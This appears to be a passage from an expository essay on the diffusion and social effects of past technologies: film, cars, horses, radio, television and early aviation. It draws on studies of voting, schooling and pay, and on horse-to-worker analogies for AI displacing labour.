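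Ruth Peterson and the psychologist L. L. Thurstone measured schoolchildren's attitudes before and after showing them a film. After *The Birth of a Nation*, which glorifies the Ku Klux Klan, pupils in an Illinois town held less favourable views of Black people, and part of the change was still measurable five months later. Other researchers fitted beds in an Ohio children's institution with devices that recorded how much children moved in their sleep after seeing a film. The sociologists Herbert Blumer and Philip Hauser questioned young offenders and judged that films had played an important part in the delinquency of about 10% of the males and 25% of the females.

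The evidence for lasting harm was weaker. Frank Shuttleworth and Mark May compared children who went to the cinema often with children who seldom went. The frequent cinemagoers did worse at school and their teachers rated their behaviour lower, but the two groups differed little in most attitudes. The comparison also could not show whether films caused bad behaviour or whether children who behaved badly went to more films. Blumer and Hauser relied largely on the accounts of offenders, who may have blamed films to excuse their own behaviour.

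Most of the public learned about the research through *Our Movie Made Children* (1933), a popular book by the journalist Henry James Forman that presented the findings as much more alarming and certain than the researchers had. The philosopher Mortimer Adler attacked the studies' methods and reasoning at length in *Art and Prudence* (1937). Later historians have been kinder to the researchers than to Forman. The attitude experiments influenced later work on persuasion.

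The film industry had already acted by the time Adler's criticism appeared. In March 1930 the studios adopted a production code with rules on how films could portray crime, sex and religion. They enforced it loosely until 1934, when Catholic organisations threatened a mass boycott. The studios' trade association then set up an office under Joseph Breen to approve scripts and finished films, and member companies could be fined $25,000 for releasing a film without the office's approval. The Payne Fund books added to the pressure for enforcement, but they cannot have prompted the rules, which were adopted three years before the first of the books appeared. The code remained in force until 1968, when the industry replaced it with age ratings.

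## Cars, roads and the end of the working horse

A car was of little use without roads, fuel and someone to mend it, whereas a cinema needed only a hall and a projector. Karl Benz patented a petrol-driven three-wheeler in Germany in 1886, and for the next twenty years cars were mostly luxuries for the rich. *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900–1995* (Federal Highway Administration, 1997) shows their later spread in the United States, counting cars, lorries and buses together.

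| Year | Registered motor vehicles | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 8,000 | – |
| 1910 | 468,500 | 50% |
| 1920 | 9.24 million | 35% |
| 1929 | 26.70 million | 13% |

By 1929 there was a vehicle for every four or five Americans, and vehicle ownership seemed to be near the top of its S-curve. The Depression and the war then held sales back, and registrations fell to 24.2 million in 1933 and had reached only 31.0 million in 1945. They passed 49 million in 1950 and 108 million in 1970, as many households bought a second car. A forecaster fitting a curve in 1945 might have put the ceiling only a little above thirty million.

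### The assembly line and the price of a car

The Ford Motor Company launched the Model T in 1908. According to *Ford's Model T* (The Henry Ford), dealers had ordered 15,000 before the factory built the first one, so the company's problem was making enough of them. In 1910 it moved to a vast new plant at Highland Park, near Detroit. Until 1913, teams of workers walked from one car to the next. That year, engineers introduced a moving assembly line, which carried the cars past workers who each repeated a single task.

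The time to assemble a chassis fell from more than twelve hours to about one and a half. Ford gives similar figures for a complete car, but they cover only the assembly of finished parts, not the many more hours spent making the engine and other components. The company's estimate that the new method cut labour costs per vehicle by more than half is a better guide to the overall saving.

The Model T runabout cost $825 in 1909, $345 in 1916 and $260 in 1925. Adjusted for inflation, the price fell by more than 80% from 1909 to 1925, based on figures in Automotive History's *Why the Ford Model T Changed the World and Made Cars Affordable*. IEEE Spectrum calculates that by 1925 the car cost about two and a half months of an average worker's wages. The assembly line was only part of the reason, since prices had begun to fall before it was introduced in 1913, and Ford also credits interchangeable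 parts.

Ford's gains came within a few years, while most manufacturers took decades to benefit from electric motors. Ford was designing a new process in a new building and had little existing equipment to protect.

### Roads, fuel, repairs and credit

Roads took longest. A federal survey in 1904 found that only about 7% of rural road mileage had any hard surface, and most of that was gravel. Congress began sharing the cost of main roads in 1916. Oregon introduced the first state petrol tax in 1919, and every state had one by 1929. Even so, less than a quarter of rural mileage had a hard surface in 1930. The interstate motorways, which Congress funded in 1956, took more than three decades to build.

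The fuel supply network took about twenty-five years to build. Early motorists bought petrol in cans from general stores. The first purpose-built filling stations opened around 1905, and by 1929 there were more than 120,000. From 1913, refiners also got more petrol from each barrel by using heat and pressure to break down heavier oils.

Blacksmiths, bicycle mechanics and owners did many of the early car repairs, and garages grew into a national trade during the 1910s and 1920s. Farmers who bought tractors had to learn to maintain the engines themselves (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

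Consumer credit spread fastest, because lenders had almost nothing to build. General Motors set up its own finance company in 1919, and by the mid-1920s buyers were paying for most new cars in instalments.

Cars spread before most rural roads were improved. In 1920, more than nine million vehicles were in use, while over four-fifths of rural roads were still dirt. The Model T stood high off the ground to clear the ruts. The new owners then pressed governments for better roads. Paving probably affected what people could do with a car, such as commuting every day or hauling goods between cities, more than whether they bought one.

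### The fall of the horse

Earlier transport technologies had made horses more useful. A horse towing a canal boat could move about fifty times as much cargo as it could pull in a cart, and some observers expected canals to reduce the number of horses needed. But cheaper transport led people to send far more goods. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, total demand for horses held steady or grew. Railways replaced stagecoaches, yet cities needed more horses to pull carts and omnibuses. Americans had six times as many horses and mules in 1900 as in 1840.

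*The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) reports that the U.S. equine population peaked at about 26.5 million in 1915. It was 18.9 million in 1930, 7.6 million in 1950 and 3.1 million in 1960, 88% below the peak. The decline sped up, averaging 2.2% a year from 1915 to 1930, 3.2% from 1930 to 1945 and 8.5% from 1945 to 1960.

Cars and lorries replaced horses in towns, and tractors replaced them on farms. Southeast AgNet, citing the Census of Agriculture, reports that the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, by which time they outnumbered horses and mules. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a 1943 study in the South, in which using a tractor instead of mules for certain jobs cut operating costs per acre by up to half. But small cotton and tobacco farms often could not afford a tractor for so few acres. *The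 Horse and Mule Outlook* (Frame, 1927) reports that the number of mules, which worked mainly in the South, rose from 4.95 million to 5.73 million between 1919 and 1927. Over the same years, the number of horses fell from about 21.5 million to 15.3 million.

In the 1920s, horse and mule prices were lower relative to other prices than at any time since the Civil War, and farmers bred fewer replacements. The Department of Agriculture misread the trend and, Time reported, responded to the falling numbers in the mid-1920s by advising farmers to breed more mares. Later, many of the animals went to slaughter. By Csorba's figures, the share of horses and mules disappearing from farms that became animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, rose from 6% in 1940 to 49% in 1956.

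Counts of living horses and mules understate how quickly the animals lost their work, because a horse can live for many years after it is no longer needed. In 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days.

### The analogy with human workers

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983; republished on the website Fabius Maximus, 2015). He argued that a machine can in principle replace anyone who works by following specific instructions, so people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, much as horses had. He saw no more reason to assume that every displaced worker could retrain for another job than that every displaced horse could. Lower wages might delay the change, as smaller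 rations of oats might have delayed the tractor, but machines can keep getting cheaper, whereas wages and rations can't fall below what people and horses need to eat.

Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) describes the same limit. After the 1910s, an additional horse was no longer worth its feed and care. If the same became true of an additional worker, people who owned no property would have nothing to live on.

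Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argues in the essay *Horses* (2025) that engines improved steadily but suddenly became good enough to replace horses. Jones estimates that engines improved by roughly 20% a decade for two centuries, and for most of that time horses were unaffected. Then, Jones writes, 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Jones hopes that people will get two decades, as horses did, but expects them to get much less.

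Kilby's figures show that the horse population fell by about 60% between 1930 and 1950. A fall of nearly 90% took from 1915 to 1960, and the population took about 26 years to halve. The light petrol engine that displaced horses was a new kind of machine that had existed for only a few decades, so two centuries of steady improvement is a misleading description. The history still supports a weaker version of Jones's argument. Demand for horses' work had survived canals and railways, but that did not show how horses would fare against cars and tractors. The fact that human employment has survived every earlier machine is the same kind of evidence.

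The best-known reply is that people have powers horses lacked. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, point out that people can own capital, vote and revolt. A government could tax the owners of machines and pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska does with part of its oil revenue; each eligible resident received $1,884 in 2014. They concede that ownership is very unequal, and quote an estimate that the poorest half of a society generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth.

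Leontief himself had written, only half in jest, that if 20 million unemployed horses had been able to vote, Congress might have paid to put them out to pasture. His serious proposal was to share out the remaining work through shorter hours and to top up wages with public payments. Votes and property could protect people's incomes without preserving demand for their labour, so the reply does not refute Leontief's forecast about work.

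Brynjolfsson and McAfee also gave two reasons to expect demand for human work to last. They thought machines were unlikely to do everything better than people for at least another decade, and that people want some services from other people. They were writing in 2015, so that decade has passed, but the second reason does not depend on what machines can do.

Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, develops the argument that people do thousands of jobs while horses had essentially one, and that when one product gets cheaper, people spend the savings on others. As goods became cheaper, Americans moved their spending towards services, which now take about two-thirds of it and pay a larger share of their revenue to workers than goods producers do. Human labour would become worthless only if nothing people buy required any of it at any stage of production. Albrecht supposes that AI does all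 the work in 85% of the economy and that labour makes up at least 30% of the cost of the rest. Workers would then still receive at least 4.5% of all spending (0.15 × 0.30).

This is a very high bar for collapse. Horses did not meet it either, since three million of them remained in 1960. If workers receive about 60% of income today, a fall to 4.5% would leave their total pay unchanged only if the economy grew about thirteenfold. That would take around 130 years at 2% growth and ten years at 30%. Albrecht also discusses the economist Philip Trammell's objection that AI may keep inventing new products that compete with human services, as newer soft drinks cut the original Coca-Cola's market share from half to less than a fifth even though many people still liked it.

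By around 2000, most American horses were kept for riding, sport and company. Their owners wanted a horse, not just transport, much as Brynjolfsson and McAfee expect people to want a human teacher or therapist. Estimates of the horse population at that time range from about 5 million to 9 million, depending on the survey. But even the highest estimate is only about a third of the 1915 population, although the country had nearly three times as many people by 2000.

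### Suburbs, shopping, courtship and oil

Daly notes that some Americans feared early cars as dangerous or even evil. Few of them foresaw how cars would change where people lived. Trams and railways had already produced suburbs along their lines, and cars opened up the land in between. Suburbs held about 7% of the American population in 1910, 23% in 1950 and 50% in 2000. Government-backed mortgages also contributed to this growth.

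Shops adapted to customers who drove. In 1923 a developer in Kansas City opened Country Club Plaza, one of the first shopping districts designed for people arriving by car. Sears, which had sold to farm families by post, began opening shops in 1925, once many of those families could drive to town. The first fully enclosed, air-conditioned shopping mall opened in a suburb of Minneapolis in 1956.

Cars also let young couples get away from their parents. The sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd studied Muncie, Indiana, in the 1920s for their book *Middletown* (1929). They found that in a single year the juvenile court had recorded a location for thirty girls charged with "sex crimes", and for nineteen of them the location was a car. The sample is small, and the police may have looked in parked cars more often than elsewhere, but townspeople told the Lynds much the same thing.

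Dependence on imported oil took longest to appear. The United States was the world's largest oil producer when Americans took up driving, and for decades fuel seemed plentiful. By 1973 imports met about a third of the country's demand. That October, Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States, and within months the world price had roughly quadrupled. Congress responded with a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour. By then, tens of millions of people lived in places where they could not get to work without a car.

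### Road deaths and the timing of regulation

According to federal figures, about 24 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove in 1921, compared with 1.26 in 2023. The death rate per mile fell by about 95%, but people drove many more miles. Annual deaths rose from about 13,000 in 1921 to about 51,000 in 1966, and were still about 41,000 in 2023. About 12 of every 100,000 people died in both 1921 and 2023.

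Governments began regulating drivers early, long before they regulated manufacturers. Connecticut set a statewide speed limit in 1901. Massachusetts and Missouri required licences from 1903, when the country had about 33,000 cars, and Rhode Island introduced a driving test in 1908. Other states were much slower. South Dakota did not require a licence until 1954 or a test until 1959. Cleveland installed an electric traffic signal in 1914, and a national conference produced a model traffic code for the states in 1926.

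Congress did not give the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars until 1966, eighty years after Benz's patent. By then Americans had 94 million vehicles. The first general standards, which included seat belts, took effect in 1968. In 1984 New York became the first state to require drivers to wear seat belts.

It is hard to tell how many people died because of the delay. Deaths per mile fell by about 77% between 1921 and 1966, as roads improved and drivers gained experience, and by about 77% again between 1966 and 2023. The decline was slightly faster before the federal standards than after, but the easiest improvements probably came first, and the later decline might have been even slower without the standards.

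## Radio and television, and how their social effects were measured

Unlike a car, a radio needed only power and a station within range. Regular broadcasting began in the United States in 1920. The Census Bureau's historical series shows how quickly American households bought radios and, a generation later, televisions.

| Year | Households with a radio | Year | Households with a television |
|---|---|---|---|
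| 1922 | 0.2% | 1948 | 0.4% |
| 1925 | 10% | 1950 | 9% |
| 1930 | 46% | 1952 | 34% |
| 1935 | 67% | 1955 | 65% |
| 1940 | 82% | 1960 | 87% |

The radio figures are trade estimates and may be a little high, since the census of April 1930 found radios in only 40% of homes. Even so, radio went from a tenth of households to four-fifths in about fifteen years, compared with about eight for television and more than thirty for electricity. The telephone was slower still. About 35% of households had one in 1920, more than forty years after its invention, and only 37% had one in 1940, because many families gave up their telephones during the Depression. Many other families bought their first radio during those years.

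Telephone companies and electric utilities had to run a wire to each home and charge for service every month, but a radio station could reach every home within range from one transmitter, at no extra cost per listener. American families bought a set once, and advertisers paid for the programmes. German listeners had to pay 2 marks a month, about the price of a newspaper subscription, according to *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015). In 1934 a third of German households had a radio, compared with nearly two-thirds of American ones, though Germans were also poorer.

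Radio benefited from the slow spread of electricity before it. By 1930 most American homes already had power for a set, and farm families without it could use batteries. Television had even more to build on. Gentzkow (2006) points out in *Television and Voter Turnout* that the radio industry had already developed networks and news formats. Factories that had made military electronics could switch to televisions, and families had savings to spend after years of rationing.

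Television's spread looks slower if we count from its first public demonstration in 1923, about thirty years before it reached half of American homes. Sets went on sale in 1938. Stations could broadcast commercially from July 1941, but the government soon banned the building of new stations to save materials for the war, during which Americans had fewer than 20,000 sets in use.

### Comparing places instead of viewers

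By 1950 the average household with a television watched it for four and a half hours a day. It is hard to tell how this viewing affected people, because families who watched a lot differed from families who watched little in income, education and much else. Using 1965 data on American schoolchildren, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) showed in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* that heavy viewing could look clearly harmful or clearly beneficial to test scores, depending on which family characteristics they held constant.

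Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing places, because families did not choose when a station opened nearby or how hills affected its signal. Signals travelled far beyond the cities that attracted the stations. The Chicago television market included Cook County, with 4,726 people per square mile, and Newton County, Indiana, with 27. Newton County got television early only because it was near Chicago, so researchers can compare it with similar rural counties that were too far from any big city to get it early.

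An engineering mistake made these comparisons more informative. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American stations, issued more than 100 television licences between 1946 and 1948, then realised that stations in neighbouring markets were so close together that their signals interfered. It stopped issuing licences from September 1948 to April 1952 while it worked out a new plan. In 1950 about half of the population lived within reach of a signal, and most of the others had to wait for the freeze to end. The freeze created a natural experiment because, for several years, some places had television and similar places did not, for a reason unrelated to their politics, schools or labour markets.

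The timing of television's arrival was still not random, because stations had opened first in the largest and richest markets, and the freeze lengthened the gap between early and late markets without changing their order much. Population and income explain about 69% of the variation in when markets got television. Gentzkow found no clear relationship between the remaining variation and education, age, race or earlier voter turnout. Studies that use the freeze therefore adjust for population and income.

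Most of them use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose turnout falls from 60% to 55% in a county that got television in 1949, and from 58% to 56% in a similar county that had to wait until 1953. Turnout fell by five points in the first county and two in the second, so the method attributes the extra three points to television. Gentzkow applies the same idea to thousands of counties at once:

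Y_it = α_i + δ_rt + γTV_it + βX_it + ε_it

Y is turnout in county *i* in year *t*, and TV is the number of years since the county got its first station. The term α captures lasting differences between counties, δ captures anything that changed across all of region *r* in a given year, X contains other county characteristics, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient γ is the change in turnout for each additional year of television.

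### Radio and politics

German radio is an unusually direct test of whether a medium's effects depend on who controls it. Between 1926 and 1928 a regulation kept politics off the air. In 1929 the elected government began broadcasting pro-government political news and speeches and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. After Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations. Nazi politicians had spoken on the radio four times in the previous ten years, but spoke 28 times in the five weeks before the March 1933 election.

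Adena and colleagues calculated the strength of the radio signal in more than 900 districts from the location and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. They compared the Nazi vote in districts with stronger and weaker signals, adjusting for population, occupations, religion, unemployment and earlier voting. In 1928, when radio was still apolitical, the signal made no detectable difference. In 1930 the Nazi vote grew more slowly where more people could listen, and in March 1933 it grew faster. The effect reversed even when the researchers held each district's signal constant, so new transmitters cannot explain the change.

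To estimate the total effect, they used the signal to predict the share of households in each district that subscribed to radio. Each extra percentage point of subscribers reduced the growth of the Nazi vote by 0.217 points in 1930 and increased it by 0.128 points in 1933. The average predicted share was 18.76% in 1930 and 22.83% in 1933. Multiplying each year's effect by its average share gives a loss of 4.1 points in 1930 and a gain of 2.9 points in 1933. Without radio, the Nazis would have won about 22.3% of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%.

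These totals are less certain than the direction of the effect, because they extrapolate from differences between districts to a Germany with no radio at all. The totals suggest that radio was a secondary cause of the Nazis' rise. The party's vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to about 18% in 1930, even though radio was reducing its support. Radio accounted for about a quarter of the party's gain between November 1932 and March 1933. During the March campaign, the government also arrested Communist leaders, and Nazis attacked Social Democratic meetings.

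Nazi control of radio did not guarantee that listeners would accept the message. Adena and colleagues measured local hostility to Jews by antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* and by deportations of Jews before 1942, which mostly followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. On average, both were more common in towns with a stronger radio signal. Deportations were 21% higher where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, a typical difference between towns. The effect was largest where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. In towns where Jews had lived at that time without being attacked, Nazi broadcasts reduced both deportations and letters.

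In the United States, a private speaker could reach a national audience by buying airtime. The Catholic priest Charles Coughlin built his own network of stations and attracted about 30 million listeners a week in the 1930s. He had supported President Franklin Roosevelt but campaigned against him in the 1936 election. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang 2021) finds that Roosevelt did worse in that election in counties with greater exposure to Coughlin's broadcasts, especially among Catholics, and that Coughlin's influence outlasted his time on the air.

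In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang explains that he used each station's frequency and power to calculate its signal, then compared counties that were otherwise almost identical. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced Roosevelt's vote share by roughly 4% of its average level, though he still won 46 of the 48 states. An earlier summary, in ScienceNews' *Tianyi Wang*, puts the effect at about two percentage points.

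Wang also estimates that Coughlin persuaded about 28% of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt. This rate is compatible with a small change in the result, because many voters never listened and the compared counties differed only in how well they could hear him. Wang says most studies of news media find rates between 6% and 20%. Adena and colleagues estimate 36.8% for the German government's message in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazis' in 1933, but their figures depend on the assumption that each subscription reached four voters. They note that it is easier to persuade people not to vote for a party than to vote for it.

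Coughlin became more openly antisemitic in the late 1930s. After that, cities with better reception of his programme were more likely to form a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. Wang found no such effect in the earlier period. In 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters forced Coughlin off the air.

Radio could also change whom politicians tried to please. If voters with radios know more about what a government has done for them, politicians gain more by spending money on them. Strömberg (2004), in *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, tested this on a large relief programme of the New Deal, Roosevelt's response to the Depression. Counties with many radio listeners received more relief money than counties with similar poverty and unemployment but fewer listeners, and Strömberg describes the effect as large. Radio could therefore redirect public money without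 changing anyone's vote. However, households choose whether to buy a radio, so comparing places by radio ownership is less reliable than comparing them by signal strength.

In *Fireside Chats*, Pedemonte (2020) finds that people spent more on durable goods in cities with greater exposure to a 1935 radio broadcast in which Roosevelt presented new social policies.

### Television, voting and children

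Television reduced voter turnout in the United States, though some broadcasters had expected it to bring voters closer to politics. Gentzkow followed about 3,000 counties from 1940 to 1970. In midterm elections, when Americans elect members of Congress but not a president, each decade of television lowered turnout by about two percentage points. In presidential years the estimated fall was 0.7 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

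Gentzkow's preferred estimate is that television had lowered midterm turnout outside the South by 5.6 percentage points by 1970, about half of the total decline since the 1950s. The estimate leaves out the South because changes in Black Americans' access to the vote complicate the analysis there. Two other versions of the calculation give 4.1 and 9.5 points, and Gentzkow warns against relying on any exact figure.

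The most likely explanation is that television drew people away from the news. Until 1963 the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted fifteen minutes. Local stations usually broadcast half an hour of news, but twenty minutes of it was sport and weather. In a national survey of the 1952 election, people in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely than similar people elsewhere to have read about the campaign in a newspaper, and 28 points less likely to have followed it on the radio. Among people who intended to vote for a member of the House of Representatives, those in counties with television were about 25 points less likely to be able to name a candidate. The survey figures come from a single year, so they may partly reflect differences between the counties that existed before television.

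The explanation is also consistent with where turnout fell most. Television lowered midterm turnout more in markets that contained many congressional districts, where a station could give little time to each local contest. However, the survey did not show that people in these markets knew less about their local candidates than people in other markets with television.

Radio seems to have had the opposite effect. Gentzkow cites Strömberg's finding that it raised turnout in elections for governor during the 1930s. People could read a newspaper while listening to the radio, and newspaper circulation fell when television arrived but not when radio did. Radio also carried far more news than television. Even in 1950, the radio networks scheduled about seven times as much.

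Television raised voter turnout in Norway, where a public broadcaster had the only channel. *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016) compares municipalities that got a signal at different times in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly because of geography. The contrast with the United States suggests that the effect on turnout depended on what stations showed, which depended on who ran them and who paid for the programmes. But Norway's parties and elections also differed from those in the United States, so ownership may not be the only reason for the contrast.

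Parents and doctors worried about young children from the start, and some later blamed television for falling scores on American college entrance tests. Surveys from the time found clear changes in how children spent their days. In one Canadian town, six-year-olds watched for an hour and forty minutes a day. They played for 33 minutes less and slept for 13 minutes less than children in a similar town without television.

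Gentzkow and Shapiro looked for lasting harm from early television viewing in the test scores of about 300,000 American pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12 in 1965. The oldest were born in 1948 and the youngest in 1954. In a city that got television in 1954, the oldest pupils had spent almost all of their preschool years without it, while the youngest had grown up with it. In a city that got television in 1948, all three groups could have watched from an early age. If early viewing did lasting damage, older pupils should have done better relative to younger ones in the 1954 city than in the 1948 city.

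Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that an extra year with a television at home between the ages of two and six raised average test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. Their results rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 standard deviations per year, or less than half a point on an IQ scale. Gains in reading and general knowledge were somewhat larger, at 0.06 and 0.07, but still uncertain. Children benefited most if their mothers had not finished high school or if their family did not mainly speak English at home. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest that the effect of television depends on what a child would otherwise have been doing.

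The study is strong evidence against severe damage, but weaker evidence against moderate harm. If yearly effects add up, the largest yearly loss consistent with the results would total 0.15 standard deviations over five years. The study also did not test viewing at school age, short-term effects on behaviour, or programmes made after the 1950s.

### Television and entertainers' pay

Television also changed who could make a living as a performer. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen argued that when a technology lets performers serve a much larger audience, the best of them take customers from everyone else. Cinema had done this, but a film could play all over the country, so researchers have few differences between cities to study. Early television stations, by contrast, mostly broadcast live from studios near their antennas, so each city with a station briefly had its own stars.

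Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, used census data from 1940 to 1970 to compare actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets. A new television station increased the share of local entertainers who were among the highest-paid 1% of Americans by about four percentage points, from a baseline of about 4%. Gains were smaller just below the top, and the number of entertainers with mid-level pay fell.

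The arrival of a television signal reduced the number of entertainers working in an area by about 13%, though the true loss could have been anywhere from about 1% to more than 20%. Many towns received the signal but had no studio, so performers there faced new competition without any chance of appearing on the local station.

As a further check, Koenig looked at places that had been about to get a station when the FCC froze new licences. Top pay among entertainers did not rise there, so a general boom in towns next in line for television cannot explain the result. Koenig also traced people listed as television stars in 1950 back to the 1940 census. Roughly 60% had already been among the best-paid tenth of earners, so television mostly increased the success of established performers.

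Koenig told the American Economic Association that listening to two mediocre comedians is much less rewarding than listening to one good show. Average workers would lose less in jobs where several of them together can replace one excellent worker, so a technology that extends a worker's reach won't necessarily concentrate pay at the top.

### Changes that reached every place at once

Most of these studies find effects of a few percentage points, which seems small for inventions that occupied people for hours every day. The method may be part of the reason, because comparing places misses anything that changed everywhere at once. In Gentzkow's equation, the term δ absorbs such changes. If television led parties to run more national campaigns, and these lowered turnout equally in counties with and without a station, his estimate would leave that effect out. AI chatbots reached most of the world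 through phones and computers that people already owned, so researchers have fewer chances to compare places that got them early with places that got them later.

The videotape recorder, introduced in 1956, allowed stations to show programmes made elsewhere, and production moved to a few national centres. Korla Pandit, an organist who had been a local television favourite in Los Angeles, failed to become a national star, and by the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at the openings of shopping malls. Koenig found that by 1970 having a local station no longer raised the share of local entertainers with very high pay. But entertainers' pay across the country was more unequal in 1970 than in 1940. Successful performers now had a national audience, so comparing cities with and without a station could no longer reveal television's effect on pay.

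Television may also have affected places before they had a signal, for instance if a touring company broke up because its star had moved to a television studio. Comparing those places with ones that already had television would then understate the effect. The comparison also becomes less informative once the late places catch up. Gentzkow estimated in several ways how long television went on reducing turnout. One estimate implied that the effect would fade out in six years and another that it would take 93, and the data were not enough to determine which was closer.

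Researchers also need an outcome that someone recorded in many places before and after the technology arrived. Governments counted votes and asked about wages, but nobody kept county records of how often neighbours visited each other or what families talked about in the evening. Many of the 150 effects of radio that the sociologist William Ogburn listed in 1933 are similarly hard to test.

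## Aviation, sudden progress and the levelling-off of speed

Progress in aviation is easier to measure than the social effects of broadcasting, because aviators have kept records of speed and distance since the first powered flights. These records show that a technology can improve suddenly and then stop improving. Some of the best-known wrong forecasts about technology also date from the beginning of aviation.

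### What informed people expected before 1903

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a flying machine able to carry even one person would require the discovery of a new metal or a new force. His main reason was that weight increases faster than wing area. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing has to support twice as much. The smallest machine would therefore have the best chance, and Newcomb expected a watchmaker to build the first successful one, which would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

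In October 1903 he added the objection that speed alone keeps an aeroplane up, so he could not see how a pilot would slow down and land without falling. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints this objection.

Newcomb's arithmetic was correct, but his conclusion did not follow. Lift also grows with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can carry its eightfold weight if it flies about 41% faster. That takes more power per pound, but carmakers were already building petrol engines much lighter than the steam engines Newcomb had in mind. Designers could also change a machine's proportions as they made it bigger. In Germany during the 1890s, Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides on wings of wood and cloth, landing safely after nearly all of them.

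Newcomb also used a kind of outside view. He compared flight, which people had wanted for thousands of years, with squaring the circle, which mathematicians had attempted for just as long before proving it impossible. Nobody in 1800 would have imagined the great inventions of the nineteenth century, such as the telegraph, so he saw no reason to expect the twentieth century to deliver flight, which everybody had imagined. But unlike squaring the circle, heavier-than-air flight was known to be possible, because birds do it.

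On 7 October 1903 an aircraft built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River on launch. EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* quotes a New York Times editorial from two days later, which used the evolution of birds to estimate how long engineers would need to build a flying machine. The reasoning was that if a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to fly well, and one with no wings needed ten thousand, engineers might need between one million and ten million years. Orville and Wilbur Wright made their first powered flight 69 days after the editorial was published.

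Even Wilbur Wright had been too pessimistic. He later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*. That summer, the brothers' glider had produced much less lift than they had calculated. They then tested about 200 small wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and flew a powered aircraft in 1903.

These forecasters all judged future machines by the failures of existing ones and underestimated how quickly experimenters could learn. Newcomb and the Times also chose comparisons that had little to do with how engineers work. Wilbur Wright knew the details better than almost anyone, but his forecast was still wrong by 48 years.

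The first flights convinced few people, partly because the Wrights gave no official public demonstrations until 1908, as Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* recounts. Newcomb still doubted aviation's prospects that autumn, according to The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908). His doubts about whether aviation would be useful held up longer than his doubts about whether it was possible. The first scheduled aeroplane passenger service began in Florida in 1914 and closed after four months.

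### Measuring a jump in years

The Wright brothers' longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown of Britain flew a modified Vickers Vimy bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, counts this flight among the most abrupt advances in travel.

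The group was looking for discontinuities, or sudden jumps in a measure of performance. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how it converts a jump into years of earlier progress. If the measure had been rising by a steady amount each year, the calculation is

jump = (new record − old record) / earlier yearly gain − years since the old record

Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at that rate. Five of those years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

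Alcock and Brown averaged 106 knots in 1919, 80 knots more than the fastest passenger liner had averaged in 1909 (about 26 knots). AI Impacts puts the jump at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate, which implies that liners had been gaining just over 0.22 knots a year. At that rate, gaining 80 knots would have taken about 361 years, which is 351 more than the ten that had passed.

| Year | Craft | Speed across the Atlantic (knots) | Jump (years) |
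|---|---|---|---|
| 1884 | *Oregon*, a steamship | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | Vickers Vimy | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 | 19 |
| 1974 | SR-71, an American spy plane | 1,569 | 21 |

Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, raised the record by many more knots than the Vimy did. But its jump represents fewer years of progress at the earlier rate, because aircraft had been improving much faster than ships.

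The size of the jump also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. Between 1884 and 1909, the record rose from 18.6 to 26 knots, or about 1.3% a year. If ships had kept improving at that rate, they would have reached the 1919 flight's speed of 106 knots around 2014, making the flight a jump of 95 years instead of 351. The difference is even greater for the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of 1858. It was about 400 years ahead of its time on the usual assumptions, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if the growth in ship sizes was itself accelerating.

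### How the choice of measure changes the answer

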